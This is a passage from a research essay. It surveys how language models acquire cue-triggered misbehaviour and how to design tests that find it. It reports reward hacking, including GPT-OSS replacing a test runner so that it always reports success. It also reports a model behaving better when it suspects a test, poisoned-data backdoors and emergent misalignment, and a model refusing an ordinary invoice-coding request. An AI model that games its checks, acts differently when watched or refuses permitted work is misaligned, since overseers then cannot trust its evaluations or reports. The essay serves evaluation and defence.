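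Training with a second inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, limited the persona to a much narrower range of prompts. The persona disappeared without the inoculation prompt and returned 90 per cent of the time with it. Close paraphrases also brought it back, but the prompt with either "well-known" or "20th-century" deleted did not. So a developer who knows the exact training instruction still cannot tell how widely testers need to vary its wording.

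### Training on a model's own answers

These experiments mostly trained models on answers that other models or people had written. In much of reinforcement learning, a model instead learns from its own attempts, which researchers call *on-policy* training. On-policy training might reduce the problem, because a model that already behaves a certain way under an instruction has less to learn from examples of that behaviour.

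Dubiński and colleagues tested this with trivia questions and confidently wrong answers. The inoculation prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. They also tested it with requests for insecure code or bad security advice to use in teaching. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when the prompt includes the cue from training.

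| Model and data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

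Training on a model's own answers weakened the effect in most cases and sometimes removed it, but did almost nothing for Qwen3-32B on trivia. Another experiment ranked wrong answers from five models by how probable they were under the model being trained. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2 per cent of the time after training on the most probable answers, 8.7 per cent after training on the second most improbable, and 7.4 per cent after training on the most improbable. The conditional behaviour was generally stronger when the training answers departed further from what the model would have said anyway.

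Reasoning might help in a similar way, since a model can write down that the user wants a wrong answer before it gives one. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on answers that included such reasoning, it gave misaligned answers 3.1 per cent of the time under the inoculation prompt, against 18.4 per cent in the earlier experiment. But training on the same answers without the reasoning gave a rate of 6.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came from something else. Answer length is one possible cause, because the earlier experiment discarded answers longer than eight words and this one discarded answers shorter than twenty. Reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B, which gave misaligned answers 17 per cent of the time.

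### Gates without good examples

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models only on harmful medical advice. He included none of the good examples that may seem essential for teaching a model where not to misbehave. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the response between a start tag and an end tag.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction | With the instruction |
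|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding untagged good medical advice made little difference. The models had evidently learned to make the behaviour conditional, although the training data contained no examples of the behaviour being withheld.

This fits poorly with the simplicity argument, which favours "give harmful answers" over "give harmful answers when asked for tags". But the models were already well behaved before fine-tuning, and no example trained them to behave differently when the instruction was missing. If gradient descent stays close to where it starts, it favours the rule that requires the smaller change, which may be the one limited to prompts with tags. An unconditional goal would then have an advantage only if the model already had that goal.

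Saxena argues that the models respond to the meaning of the cue and not its exact wording. Two rephrasings of the instruction about tags still produced misaligned answers 11.2 and 10.0 per cent of the time, down from 21.8 per cent with the original wording. In another experiment, he trained Qwen to begin its response with "it looks like a duck", and found that "it quacks like a duck" worked at least as well. These results rule out a gate that requires the whole training phrase, but not one that detects a few words, because both rephrasings kept the tags and all the duck phrases kept the word "duck". The instructions also made the model begin its answers much as it had in training, and that opening could be part of the cue.

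The separation was less clean for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, Qwen gave misaligned answers 16.25 per cent of the time without the cue and 40 per cent with it. Saxena suggests that a model has difficulty confining the bad advice because ideas about money and risk turn up in so much general knowledge. All his figures for finance and sports are multiples of 1.25 per cent. That would be natural with 80 answers per condition but very unlikely with the 400 the paper describes, so small differences between the figures may mean little. He trained only small add-on matrices, leaving the original weights fixed, and does not know whether full fine-tuning would give the same result.

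### Irrelevant sentences as cues

The cue can be unrelated to the behaviour. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) added irrelevant sentences to training prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise, then tested the models without those sentences. In several of their seven set-ups, these models showed the trained behaviour less than models whose prompts had not changed between training and testing. They call this *conditionalization*, defined as behaviour that is substantially stronger when prompts contain a pattern from training than across a diverse set of prompts that lack it.

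Even switching between two bland system prompts reduced emergent misalignment. Qwen models have a default system prompt that introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers trained on insecure code with this prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant", they saw significantly less emergent misalignment than when they used the second prompt for both training and testing. Few people listing possible cues would include the default system prompt, but it is the kind of feature that stays constant in training and changes in use.

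This complicates the case for inoculation prompting. If removing an irrelevant sentence can suppress bad behaviour, some of the benefit of an inoculation prompt may come from its absence at test time rather than from explaining the behaviour away. The researchers tested this by replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings. When they trained a model to answer in French and be playful, and inoculated against playfulness, the fixed prompt suppressed both traits. The rephrasings restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, however, rephrasing also restored much of the misalignment that the fixed prompt had suppressed.

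Riché and nielsrolf conclude that conditionalization explains part of the benefit, but they cannot say how much. They think genuine inoculation accounts for most of it when the technique works well. They used fairly weak models and a single random seed for each result. Irrelevant prompts had the opposite effect in one set-up, where models learned to write in Spanish and in capital letters, and another set-up was inconclusive. Still, if a fine-tuned model's tests look different from its training data, their work gives a reason to doubt that the model is as free of unwanted behaviour as the results suggest.

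### Everyday failures in released models

The experiments described so far used deliberately bad data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for conditional behaviour in models that companies had released for general use. *Post-training* is the stage that turns a network that predicts text into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from many separate datasets, each meant to teach something different, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. A dataset may also contain accidental patterns. If most of the formally worded requests come from a coding dataset, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

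When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It had the sum right, so the form of the question must have triggered a habit of contradicting the user. When a parent wrote to Claude Opus 4.5 after accidentally locking a child in a room, the model treated the message as an amusing riddle about a donkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, apparently because the request looked like fraud.

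The researchers found these failures with SURF, an automated search for prompts that elicit a given fault. They ran it on seven models and scored the 75 prompts that each search returned. Of the prompts aimed at unjustified contradiction, 52 per cent succeeded with Haiku 4.5, 23 per cent with GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent with Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often ordinary users see the fault. The failures did not depend on exact wording. When the researchers rephrased the best prompts 20 times and sampled 100 responses to each version, most kinds of fault still appeared in tens of per cent of responses.

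The companies do not publish their post-training data, so nobody outside them can check where Haiku's habit came from. Murray and colleagues therefore studied Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2 whose training data are public. In their tracing method, TURF, a language model first describes every training prompt and response with ten short phrases each, called features, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples", and groups similar prompt features together. Given a bad response, TURF picks out the feature that makes it bad, finds the 1,000 most similar features among the training responses, and counts which kinds of prompt led to them. The likely cue is the feature of the failing prompt that appears most often in that count.

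Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with code. TURF linked this to formal vocabulary, which appeared in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 most similar training responses. For example, 85 per cent of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the data come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also said that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts in the data were about who had made Tülu 3, but they were enough for it to learn "made by Ai2" as an answer about AI models in general.

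To test whether the correlation was causal, Murray and colleagues also changed the data and retrained the model in one case. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. About 250 of its training prompts asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the correct response was to reject the premise. Either using fewer of these examples or adding questions of the same form about real inventions made the model less likely to reject true facts.

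These numbers are close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a behaviour during pretraining. The comparison is loose, because the examples came at different stages of training and taught different things. Still, it supports the earlier suggestion that a few hundred ordinary examples can have the same effect as poisoned data, even if they contain no mistakes. Each of the 250 corrections was right, and the problem was that the data lacked examples of questions whose premise was true.

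Some gates also affected how well the model performed. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets often wrote its problems in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and its solutions often used a Python package that the model could not run. When the researchers rewrote ordinary maths problems in LaTeX without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 called the package 50 per cent more often, made up its output, and got more answers wrong. Later reinforcement learning on maths, which rewarded correct answers, did not remove this behaviour.

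These faults show that ordinary post-training creates conditional behaviour that developers did not intend, and that this behaviour can get through the developers' tests and reach users. The faults do not amount to a hidden goal. A good assistant should sometimes contradict a user, refuse a request or write code, and these models did so at the wrong time.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for achieving something, so it should be a more likely source of conditional goals than copying examples. The usual concern is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model asked to write a program might alter the tests instead of making the program work. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment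 then disappeared from chat-like tests, but that up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents.

Two groups have since trained open models in similar ways, with different results. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks that they could cheat on, and both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

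The cheating carried over unevenly to new situations. The trained models cheated more than the original models in a chess environment and on unfamiliar coding tasks, especially where the scoring was obvious. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file that set their reward, though they could have found and exploited it. The researchers found almost no change on questions about values or on tests for sabotage and for helping malicious people. The researchers also told the models during training that cheating would be "terrible and evil", to see whether disobeying such an instruction would make them worse in other ways. The models cheated anyway, and still showed no broader misalignment.

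*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found conditional behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on competitive programming tasks with three known loopholes. Some models read about the loopholes in their prompts, while others first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them. Most models learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed varied widely between tests. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials of a scenario called "Frame Colleague", but in only 4 per cent of trials of one about disrupting a monitor. In a second run with a different random seed, the rates were 39 and 10 per cent.

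The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both used GPT-OSS 120b, and in the institute's experiments, too, its misalignment increased little or not at all when it learned to cheat. The clearest increases were in Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not use. The synthetic documents may also cause some of the effect, because reading them raised the misalignment scores of two models before any reinforcement learning began. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents might teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a bad character. They admit this cannot be the whole explanation, since models have also become misaligned without the documents.

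Yudelson and Ivanov observed context-dependent behaviour, but it may not have come from a gate. They think their models learned a set of tricks, along with a mild preference for using them. Such a model cheats wherever a trick fits and behaves normally elsewhere, much as the agent in the Monster Gridworld collected shields or apples depending on what was around it. If the models had acquired a general desire for reward, they should have looked harder for ways to get it. But the researchers add that the models may not have been capable enough, or that longer training might have given a different result.

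Their tests also do not rule out conditional misalignment. A commenter on the post asked whether they had put the standard questions in a coding context or used the prompts from training, and the post reports no such test. This matters because Dubiński and colleagues' models often passed the standard questions but failed when the questions came with code. The sabotage tests give some coverage because a model has to act in them, not just answer, but they were not designed to reproduce the cues from this training.

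Golechha and colleagues also found a hint of the most worrying kind of dependence, where a model behaves better when it seems to be under test. When they added sentences to the system prompt of an Olmo model that had learned to cheat, sentences suggesting a test reduced its misaligned behaviour more than sentences telling it to be aligned. In the monitor scenario, the model behaved well in every transcript where its reasoning mentioned a test. The differences and samples were small, the researchers tried only two models, and they are not confident in the effect. If the effect is real, the model could be following a conditional strategy of behaving well when observed, or it could just have learned to associate the language of tests with good behaviour.

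### Whether someone has to plant a gate

Conditional *behaviour* can arise without anyone deliberately planting it. Murray and colleagues found it in every model they searched, and in the case of the inventions they showed that a benign dataset had caused it. Dubiński and colleagues, Saxena, and Riché and nielsrolf found that fixed features of training prompts can become cues even when they carry no useful information. Inoculation prompting can also add a cue when a developer uses it to remove a fault.

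These results are consistent with a narrower claim, that training does not produce gates unrelated to its data. *Sleeper Agents* called such a gate implausible. In all these cases, the cue or something close to it appeared in training alongside the behaviour or something that generalises to it. Even the opposite instruction about unexpected characters shared most of its words with the training prompt. None of the experiments produced an unplanned gate that depended on, say, a future date.

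The evidence about *goals* is much weaker. Most of the experiments count bad answers to eight questions, and a model that gives a monstrous answer about ruling the world may not be pursuing any goal. It would be better evidence if the cue made a model work towards the same end by different means in unfamiliar tasks, as the planted sleeper agent did when it steered a user from one unsafe function to another. The reinforcement learning studies come closer because their models take actions, but a conditional goal isn't needed to explain the first study's results, and the misalignment in the second varied with the scenario and the random seed.

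The frequency is uncertain too. Most of the harmful cases come from small fine-tuning runs on data that researchers chose because it was bad, while the cases in released models are mostly harmless. Successful experiments are also more likely to be made public. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to reward hack had failed and were never published. Training almost certainly produces some kind of conditional quirk, but the probability that it produces a harmful conditional goal in a released system is unknown.

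## Designing tests for cues that can be listed

Even without knowing how likely a harmful gate is, a tester who can name the cues that it might use can work out how much testing it would take to find one. A reasonable procedure looks like this:

1. List the cues and give each one a few values. Good candidates are features that the odd examples in the training data have in common, and features that never varied there.
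2. Choose tasks in which the unwanted goal and the intended goal call for different actions.
3. Decide on the largest gate size to cover and the lowest expression rate worth detecting. These two numbers determine most of the cost.
4. Vary all the cues independently, with a fresh combination of values in each test.
5. When a cue looks suspicious, compare matched prompts that differ only in that cue.
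6. Rule out false alarms before concluding that the model has a gate.

The second step is easy to forget. A model with the goal of making its users' code insecure can still answer history questions correctly, so a thousand history questions would not reveal that goal, even with the right cues. Even on a suitable task, such as one of the distinguishing levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an agent with the wrong goal can do the right thing by chance, which is one reason expression rates fall below 100 per cent.

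### Why a few tests go a long way

If we set each of the twenty yes-or-no cues listed earlier by tossing a coin, every test covers 1,140 of the 9,120 three-cue combinations, or an eighth of them.

Any given combination is missing from one random test with probability 7/8, and from N tests with probability (7/8)^N. This falls below 5 per cent once

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(7/8) = 22.4,

so 23 tests are enough. To cover all 9,120 combinations, add up their chances of being missing. The chance that at least one is missing is at most 9,120 × (7/8)^N, which falls below 5 per cent at 91 tests. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give this bound for any number of cues and any gate size.

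Those figures assume that the behaviour appears every time its gate is active. If it appears with probability p when the gate is active, a random test shows it with probability p/8, so 1 − p/8 replaces 7/8 in both calculations. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave misaligned answers to one maritime question 4.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, the figures rise to 556 and 2,248 samples.

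In general, for M possible gates of size k and an acceptable risk δ of missing something,

N ≥ ln(M/δ) / −ln(1 − p × 2^(−k)), or roughly (2^k / p) × ln(M/δ).

The table uses a 5 per cent risk. "Any one gate" sets M to 1.

| Gate size (k) | Possible gates | Any one gate, p = 100% | Every gate, p = 100% | Any one gate, p = 4.3% | Every gate, p = 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 138 | 308 |
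| 2 | 760 | 11 | 34 | 278 | 891 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 23 | 91 | 556 | 2,248 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 47 | 221 | 1,114 | 5,297 |
| 5 | 496,128 | 95 | 508 | 2,228 | 11,982 |

The number of tests needed to cover every gate grows only logarithmically with the number of gates. For three-cue gates, going from 20 cues to 100 raises it from 91 tests to 128. Finding any particular gate still takes 23 tests.

Which column applies depends on what the tester wants to know. If a model has one three-cue gate and the tester draws the tests at random after training has finished, 23 tests have a 95 per cent chance of activating it, no matter how many other gates the model might have had. The "every gate" columns are for a tester who wants one fixed set of tests that activates every possible gate. That matters if a developer reuses the set on successive versions of a model, because any gate the set misses will go unnoticed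 every time.

The number of tests needed depends only on how often the gate is active, so its form doesn't matter either. A parity of ten cues is a complicated rule, but it is active in half of all random situations, so five tests are enough for a 95 per cent chance of activating it. "At least eight of these ten cues" takes 54 tests for the same chance. A plain conjunction of ten cues is much simpler to describe, but it is active in only one situation in 1,024, so it takes 3,067 tests, or about 71,000 samples at an expression rate of 4.3 per cent.

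This is also why testers should set the cues themselves instead of sampling ordinary prompts. If a gate needs three independent cues, each present in a tenth of ordinary prompts, a tester would need 2,995 ordinary prompts to have about the same chance of opening it as with 23 random settings of the cues.

### Covering arrays

Random tests repeat some combinations before they reach others. A *covering array* is a table of tests that someone has arranged so that every combination of a given size appears at least once. This one has five tests for four cues, and covers every setting of every pair:

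| Test | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of "yes" and "no". The first test has "no" in both. In the other four tests, each column has one "no", in a different test for each column. So one of those tests gives "no, yes", another gives "yes, no", and the remaining two give "yes, yes".

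Larger arrays for pairs work the same way, and mathematicians know exactly how small they can be. N tests can cover all pairs of n cues if n is at most C(N − 1, N/2), with N/2 rounded up. Eight tests are therefore enough for the 760 pairs of our twenty cues, and for up to 35 cues. A list of 100 cues takes ten tests and a list of 1,000 takes fourteen.

There is no such formula for larger combinations, but Lawrence and colleagues report that, for a fixed combination size, the smallest array grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of cues. An array of 18 tests that covers every three-cue combination of twenty cues was known by 1993. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, proved that 17 tests are not enough, partly by a computer search that ran for almost 512 days. They also showed that covering every four-cue combination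 of 18 cues takes 36 tests.

Testers can use NIST's ACTS tool to generate test sets that cover combinations of two to six factors, or take a ready-made array from NIST's library. Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* reports that the library holds 21,964 arrays, though some are substantially larger than the smallest known arrays with the same coverage.

The saving from 91 tests to 18 depends on a high expression rate. Because 17 tests cannot cover every combination, each of the 18 must contain one that appears in none of the others. A gate on that combination is active in only one test of the array. At an expression rate of 4.3 per cent, the tester has to repeat that test 69 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. Nobody knows beforehand which test it is, so all 18 need 69 repeats, or 1,242 samples in total. Drawing fresh random settings for each sample gives the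 same chance with 556 samples. A perfectly balanced design, in which each three-cue combination fills exactly an eighth of the samples, would need 552, only four fewer. Covering arrays suit behaviour that is reliable once triggered, or tests so expensive that a tester can run only a few dozen.

### How many cues a gate is likely to need

The choice of gate size is partly a guess, and the best data for it come from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions were needed to trigger known failures. They examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In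 a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of documented failures, and none needed more than six. In NIST's *Our Research Program*, Kuhn's group says that later work on thousands of failure reports has not found a failure involving more than six variables.

Kuhn and colleagues concluded that testing all combinations of four to six factors could come close to testing everything. Testing only pairs of factors may not be enough. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, pairwise tests detected over 80 per cent of two kinds of bug, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

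Covering larger combinations takes many more tests when each input has many values. With twenty inputs of ten values each, covering every combination of values for any four inputs might take an estimated 20,000 tests. With yes-or-no cues, it takes dozens, which is a good reason to split each cue into as few values as possible.

These data make gates look smaller than they are, because they count only failures that somebody triggered and reported, and a fault that needs ten unusual conditions may never trigger. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. An AI agent working through a long task is close to that case, since the order of events may matter.

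A more basic objection to applying the result to a trained network is that no programmer writes the network's conditions. NASA (2012) illustrates a two-factor fault with a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. In the code, the faulty line sits inside two nested "if" statements, and few programmers nest ten. A network adds up weighted signals from a great many features, so dozens of weak cues could each contribute a little to one gate. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image-recognition systems under combined distortions, describes the idea that most failures involve few factors as an assumption of the method.

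For networks, the argument for small gates has to come from training. As explained earlier, each extra cue in a conjunction halves the signal that gradient descent could use to find it. The unplanned gates found so far also seem to need only one or two cues, but most of the researchers who found them varied only one or two things, which weakens this evidence. Covering three cues is therefore a reasonable starting point for a language model, although the software data can't justify it.

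Researchers have applied combinatorial testing to machine learning in several ways. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one method that pastes known objects together into composite images to check whether a classifier still recognises each object in every combination. Another method tries to produce new combinations of active neurons inside the network. This second approach is harder to defend. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes published criticism of such uses, and *M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, cites evidence that covering more neurons does not always find more defects. *M³-Test* therefore judges a set of tests by the failures they expose. High neuron coverage does not show that the tests covered any particular gate.

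### Matched prompts and false alarms

Testing in random settings is a good way to find that something is wrong. To show that a cue is responsible, testers need pairs of *matched prompts*, identical except for that cue. Dubiński and colleagues used such pairs to test their poisoned-recipe models. One pair asked the model to choose historical figures for a special dinner party. GPT-4o's answers were misaligned 1.4 per cent of the time for the seafood version and never for the plain one.

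They sampled 100 answers to each question. If the true rate of misaligned answers were 1.4 per cent, a sample of 100 would contain none about a quarter of the time. Finding none in 100 rules out rates above about 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), but provides little evidence about lower ones. A small difference between the two versions can also be due to chance. If four of 200 answers are misaligned and the cue has no effect, all four will come from the version with the cue about 6 per cent of the time. With six misaligned answers, that chance is 1.4 per cent.

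A third version of the prompt helps show whether the model is reacting to the cue or to any change in the prompt. If "in the maritime industry" raises the rate of bad answers and "in the mining industry" doesn't, the model is probably reacting to the maritime reference. If both raise it, the model may be reacting to any mention of an industry. Running the same prompts on the model from before the suspect training shows whether the wording alone would have produced the bad answers.

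Testing many cues produces many false alarms. A tester who checks twenty harmless cues, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, should expect one false alarm. Checking all 9,120 three-cue combinations by the same standard would flag about 456. These results are best treated as leads and tested again on fresh samples, since the data that suggested a gate cannot also confirm it.

Scoring errors also cause trouble, especially when the real behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge model wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers. In 2,248 random samples, a three-cue gate with an expression rate of 4.3 per cent produces about 12 bad answers, and the judge wrongly flags about 22 good ones, so someone has to read the flagged answers. A good assistant should also respond differently to some matched prompts, as with the switch from shields to apples once the monsters had gone.

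### Finding out which gate it was

A single bad answer proves that something triggered it, but the gate could be any of the 1,350 conjunctions of up to three cues that the prompt satisfies. Testers can narrow this down by changing one cue at a time in the failing prompt. If the behaviour always appears when the gate is active, twenty more tests are enough, because the behaviour stops exactly when the changed cue belongs to the gate. If it appears only 4.3 per cent of the time, each change needs 69 samples, or 1,380 in total, and each of the seventeen irrelevant cues still has a 5 per cent chance of looking like part of the gate.

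The tester can identify the relevant cues with less work by using the original random samples. Every bad answer from a three-cue gate comes from a prompt in which those three cues have the required values, while the other seventeen cues vary freely. The probability that an irrelevant cue has the same value in all of the first ten bad answers is 1 in 512, so the chance that any of the seventeen misleads the tester is about 3 per cent. Collecting ten bad answers takes about 1,860 samples on average. This assumes that the model has one gate, that the gate is a conjunction, and that the tester has removed the false alarms. Hiess and Kampel also mention *locating arrays*, which are covering arrays with extra structure that allows the tester to identify the responsible combination from the pattern of failed tests.

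Repairing a model usually requires knowing the gate, or at least roughly where it is. Deciding not to release the model doesn't.

### When clean results mislead

Some combinations of cues are impossible. For example, if a prompt contains no text from the user, the user's writing cannot be the reason it is in Spanish. Software testers use constraints to rule out such combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which 34 of 36 combinations are valid. Testers have to give the constraints to the program that builds the array or, if the settings are random, redraw them, rather than discard impossible tests afterwards. Each discarded test covers 1,140 three-cue combinations, nearly all of them possible, and in an array of minimum size at least one of the 1,140 appears in no other test.

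Redrawing makes some cues appear less often. If two cues cannot occur together and testers redraw whenever a draw includes both, each appears in a third of the tests instead of half. A gate that requires one of them and two ordinary cues is then active in one test in twelve, and takes 35 tests to find instead of 23.

A combination that is merely strange should stay in the test set, because real users write strange prompts. But strangeness can itself become a cue. If every test request for insecure-looking code is written in formal Spanish and has an invoice attached, a clean result may only show how the model treats odd-looking prompts.

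*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first split cues with a continuous range, such as prompt length, into a finite set of values. If "long" means anything over 1,000 words and all the long test prompts have about 1,500, a gate that opens at 3,000 words stays shut in every test, although the table shows that the tester covered "long". Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the first Ariane 5, which was lost because of one condition, a horizontal velocity higher than that of Ariane 4. Varying a cue within the familiar range will not find a gate that opens outside it, even if the gate depends on that cue alone.

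A stated date can fail in a less visible way, because the model may not believe it. This matters only if the gate depends on what the model takes the date to be, rather than on the text itself. Testers can check whether the model gives the right age for someone born in 2000, or treats an event between its training and the stated date as past. Failing these checks is strong evidence that the test never set the cue, but passing them is only weak evidence that it did, because a model can do the arithmetic without believing the date. Consistent dates in files, logs and messages are likely to work better than one sentence in the prompt.

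Averages can hide a gate that testers did activate. If the behaviour appears 4.3 per cent of the time on one question out of eight and never on the others, its average rate with the gate active is about 0.5 per cent, which is easily lost among scoring errors. If the samples are spread evenly over the questions, finding a three-cue gate then takes about 4,460 samples instead of 556. In effect, the question is another cue with eight values, so testers should list it with the others and report results for each question separately.

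Finally, the gate may involve more cues than the array covers. An array that covers every three-cue combination can miss a gate of five, and clean results would not reveal the miss. Five cues have 32 settings and the array has 18 tests, so for any five cues at least 14 settings never appear. A bad answer, if one turns up, sometimes exposes the problem. The tester may identify three suspicious cues, hold them fixed, vary everything else, and find that the behaviour mostly disappears. The next step is to repeat the original prompt word for word. If the behaviour comes back often on the original prompt but rarely when only the three cues are fixed, the gate includes something else as well. If it is equally rare in both cases, the three cues may be the whole gate and the expression rate may be low.

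### When the model recognises the test

Every list of cues should include whether the model classifies its situation as a test, but testers cannot set this cue directly. The Olmo model that Golechha and colleagues studied misbehaved less when its prompt suggested a test, though the effect was uncertain. Using twenty independent cues does not prevent a model from recognising a test, because it can rely on whatever the tests have in common, such as tidy invented names or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

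The earlier formula shows how many more samples this requires. Suppose a gate opens only when three listed cues are present and the model does not think it is in a test. If the model recognises a share r of the tests, each sample is only (1 − r) times as likely to show the behaviour. The 556 samples become about 1,110 at r = 0.5 and about 5,570 at r = 0.9, and at r = 1 no number of samples is enough. Interpreting a test result therefore requires an estimate of r as well as the sample size.

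Estimating r is possible but awkward. Testers can mix test prompts with records of real use and ask the model to tell them apart. If it does no better than guessing, the test prompts probably contain no obvious sign that they are tests. If it does well, it could behave differently in tests, though it might not. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test gives a lower figure, since a model can respond to a cue without writing about it.

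Testers can make a useful matched pair by telling the model in one version that it is being tested and in the other that it is not. A large difference in behaviour shows that the model's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested, or at least on the words. Finding no difference is less informative, because the model may disbelieve the statement in both versions. It is more convincing to start from real tasks and change as little as possible, for example by taking a real coding request, with its actual files and clutter, and altering only the listed cues.

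Developers can also examine real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. With a million conversations a day, a gate that is active in one conversation in 1,000 and produces a bad answer in 4.3 per cent of those would produce about 43 bad answers daily. Finding them takes an automatic filter that makes very few mistakes, since even one false flag per 1,000 good answers would mix those 43 with about 1,000 false flags. The bad answers will also have reached users by the time they are found.

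## Searching for cues that nobody listed

Testing inputs drawn at random from ordinary use requires no list of cues, so it can catch a gate that nobody thought of, but it fails when the cue is rare. If a cue appears in one input per million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. In a service that receives 10 million inputs a day, it will appear about ten times a day.

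Testers would need about 3 million random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including the cue. If the behaviour appears only 4.3 per cent of the time when the cue is present, they would need about 70 million for the same chance of seeing it.

### The rule of three

A run of tests without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is q, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 10,000 tests, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

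At 10 million inputs a day, that bound allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

The bound applies to the cue's frequency multiplied by the expression rate. A gate that is active in one input in 5,000 and always produces the behaviour has a failure rate of 2 in 10,000. A gate that is active in one input in 100 and produces the behaviour 2 per cent of the time has the same failure rate. Either gate could produce no failures in 10,000 tests.

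The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, ten thousand restaurant bookings made without error in 2019 would not have bounded what Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant would do in a pandemic.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, its observed rate in a test of n inputs will almost always be zero. The observed rate therefore can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Testers have to search for inputs that cause failures, or estimate the probability of failure without seeing one.

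### How SURF searches

SURF, the tool that found the everyday faults in released models, looks for failing inputs. The tester describes a fault in a written rubric, and the search then runs as follows:

1. A language model breaks the prompts in a training dataset down into short descriptions, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues call these attributes. They took theirs from Tülu 3's data and used them on every model they searched.
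2. SURF draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round usually has 360 such prompts.
3. The target model answers each prompt, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. A score above 70 means an unambiguous failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it.
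5. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights.

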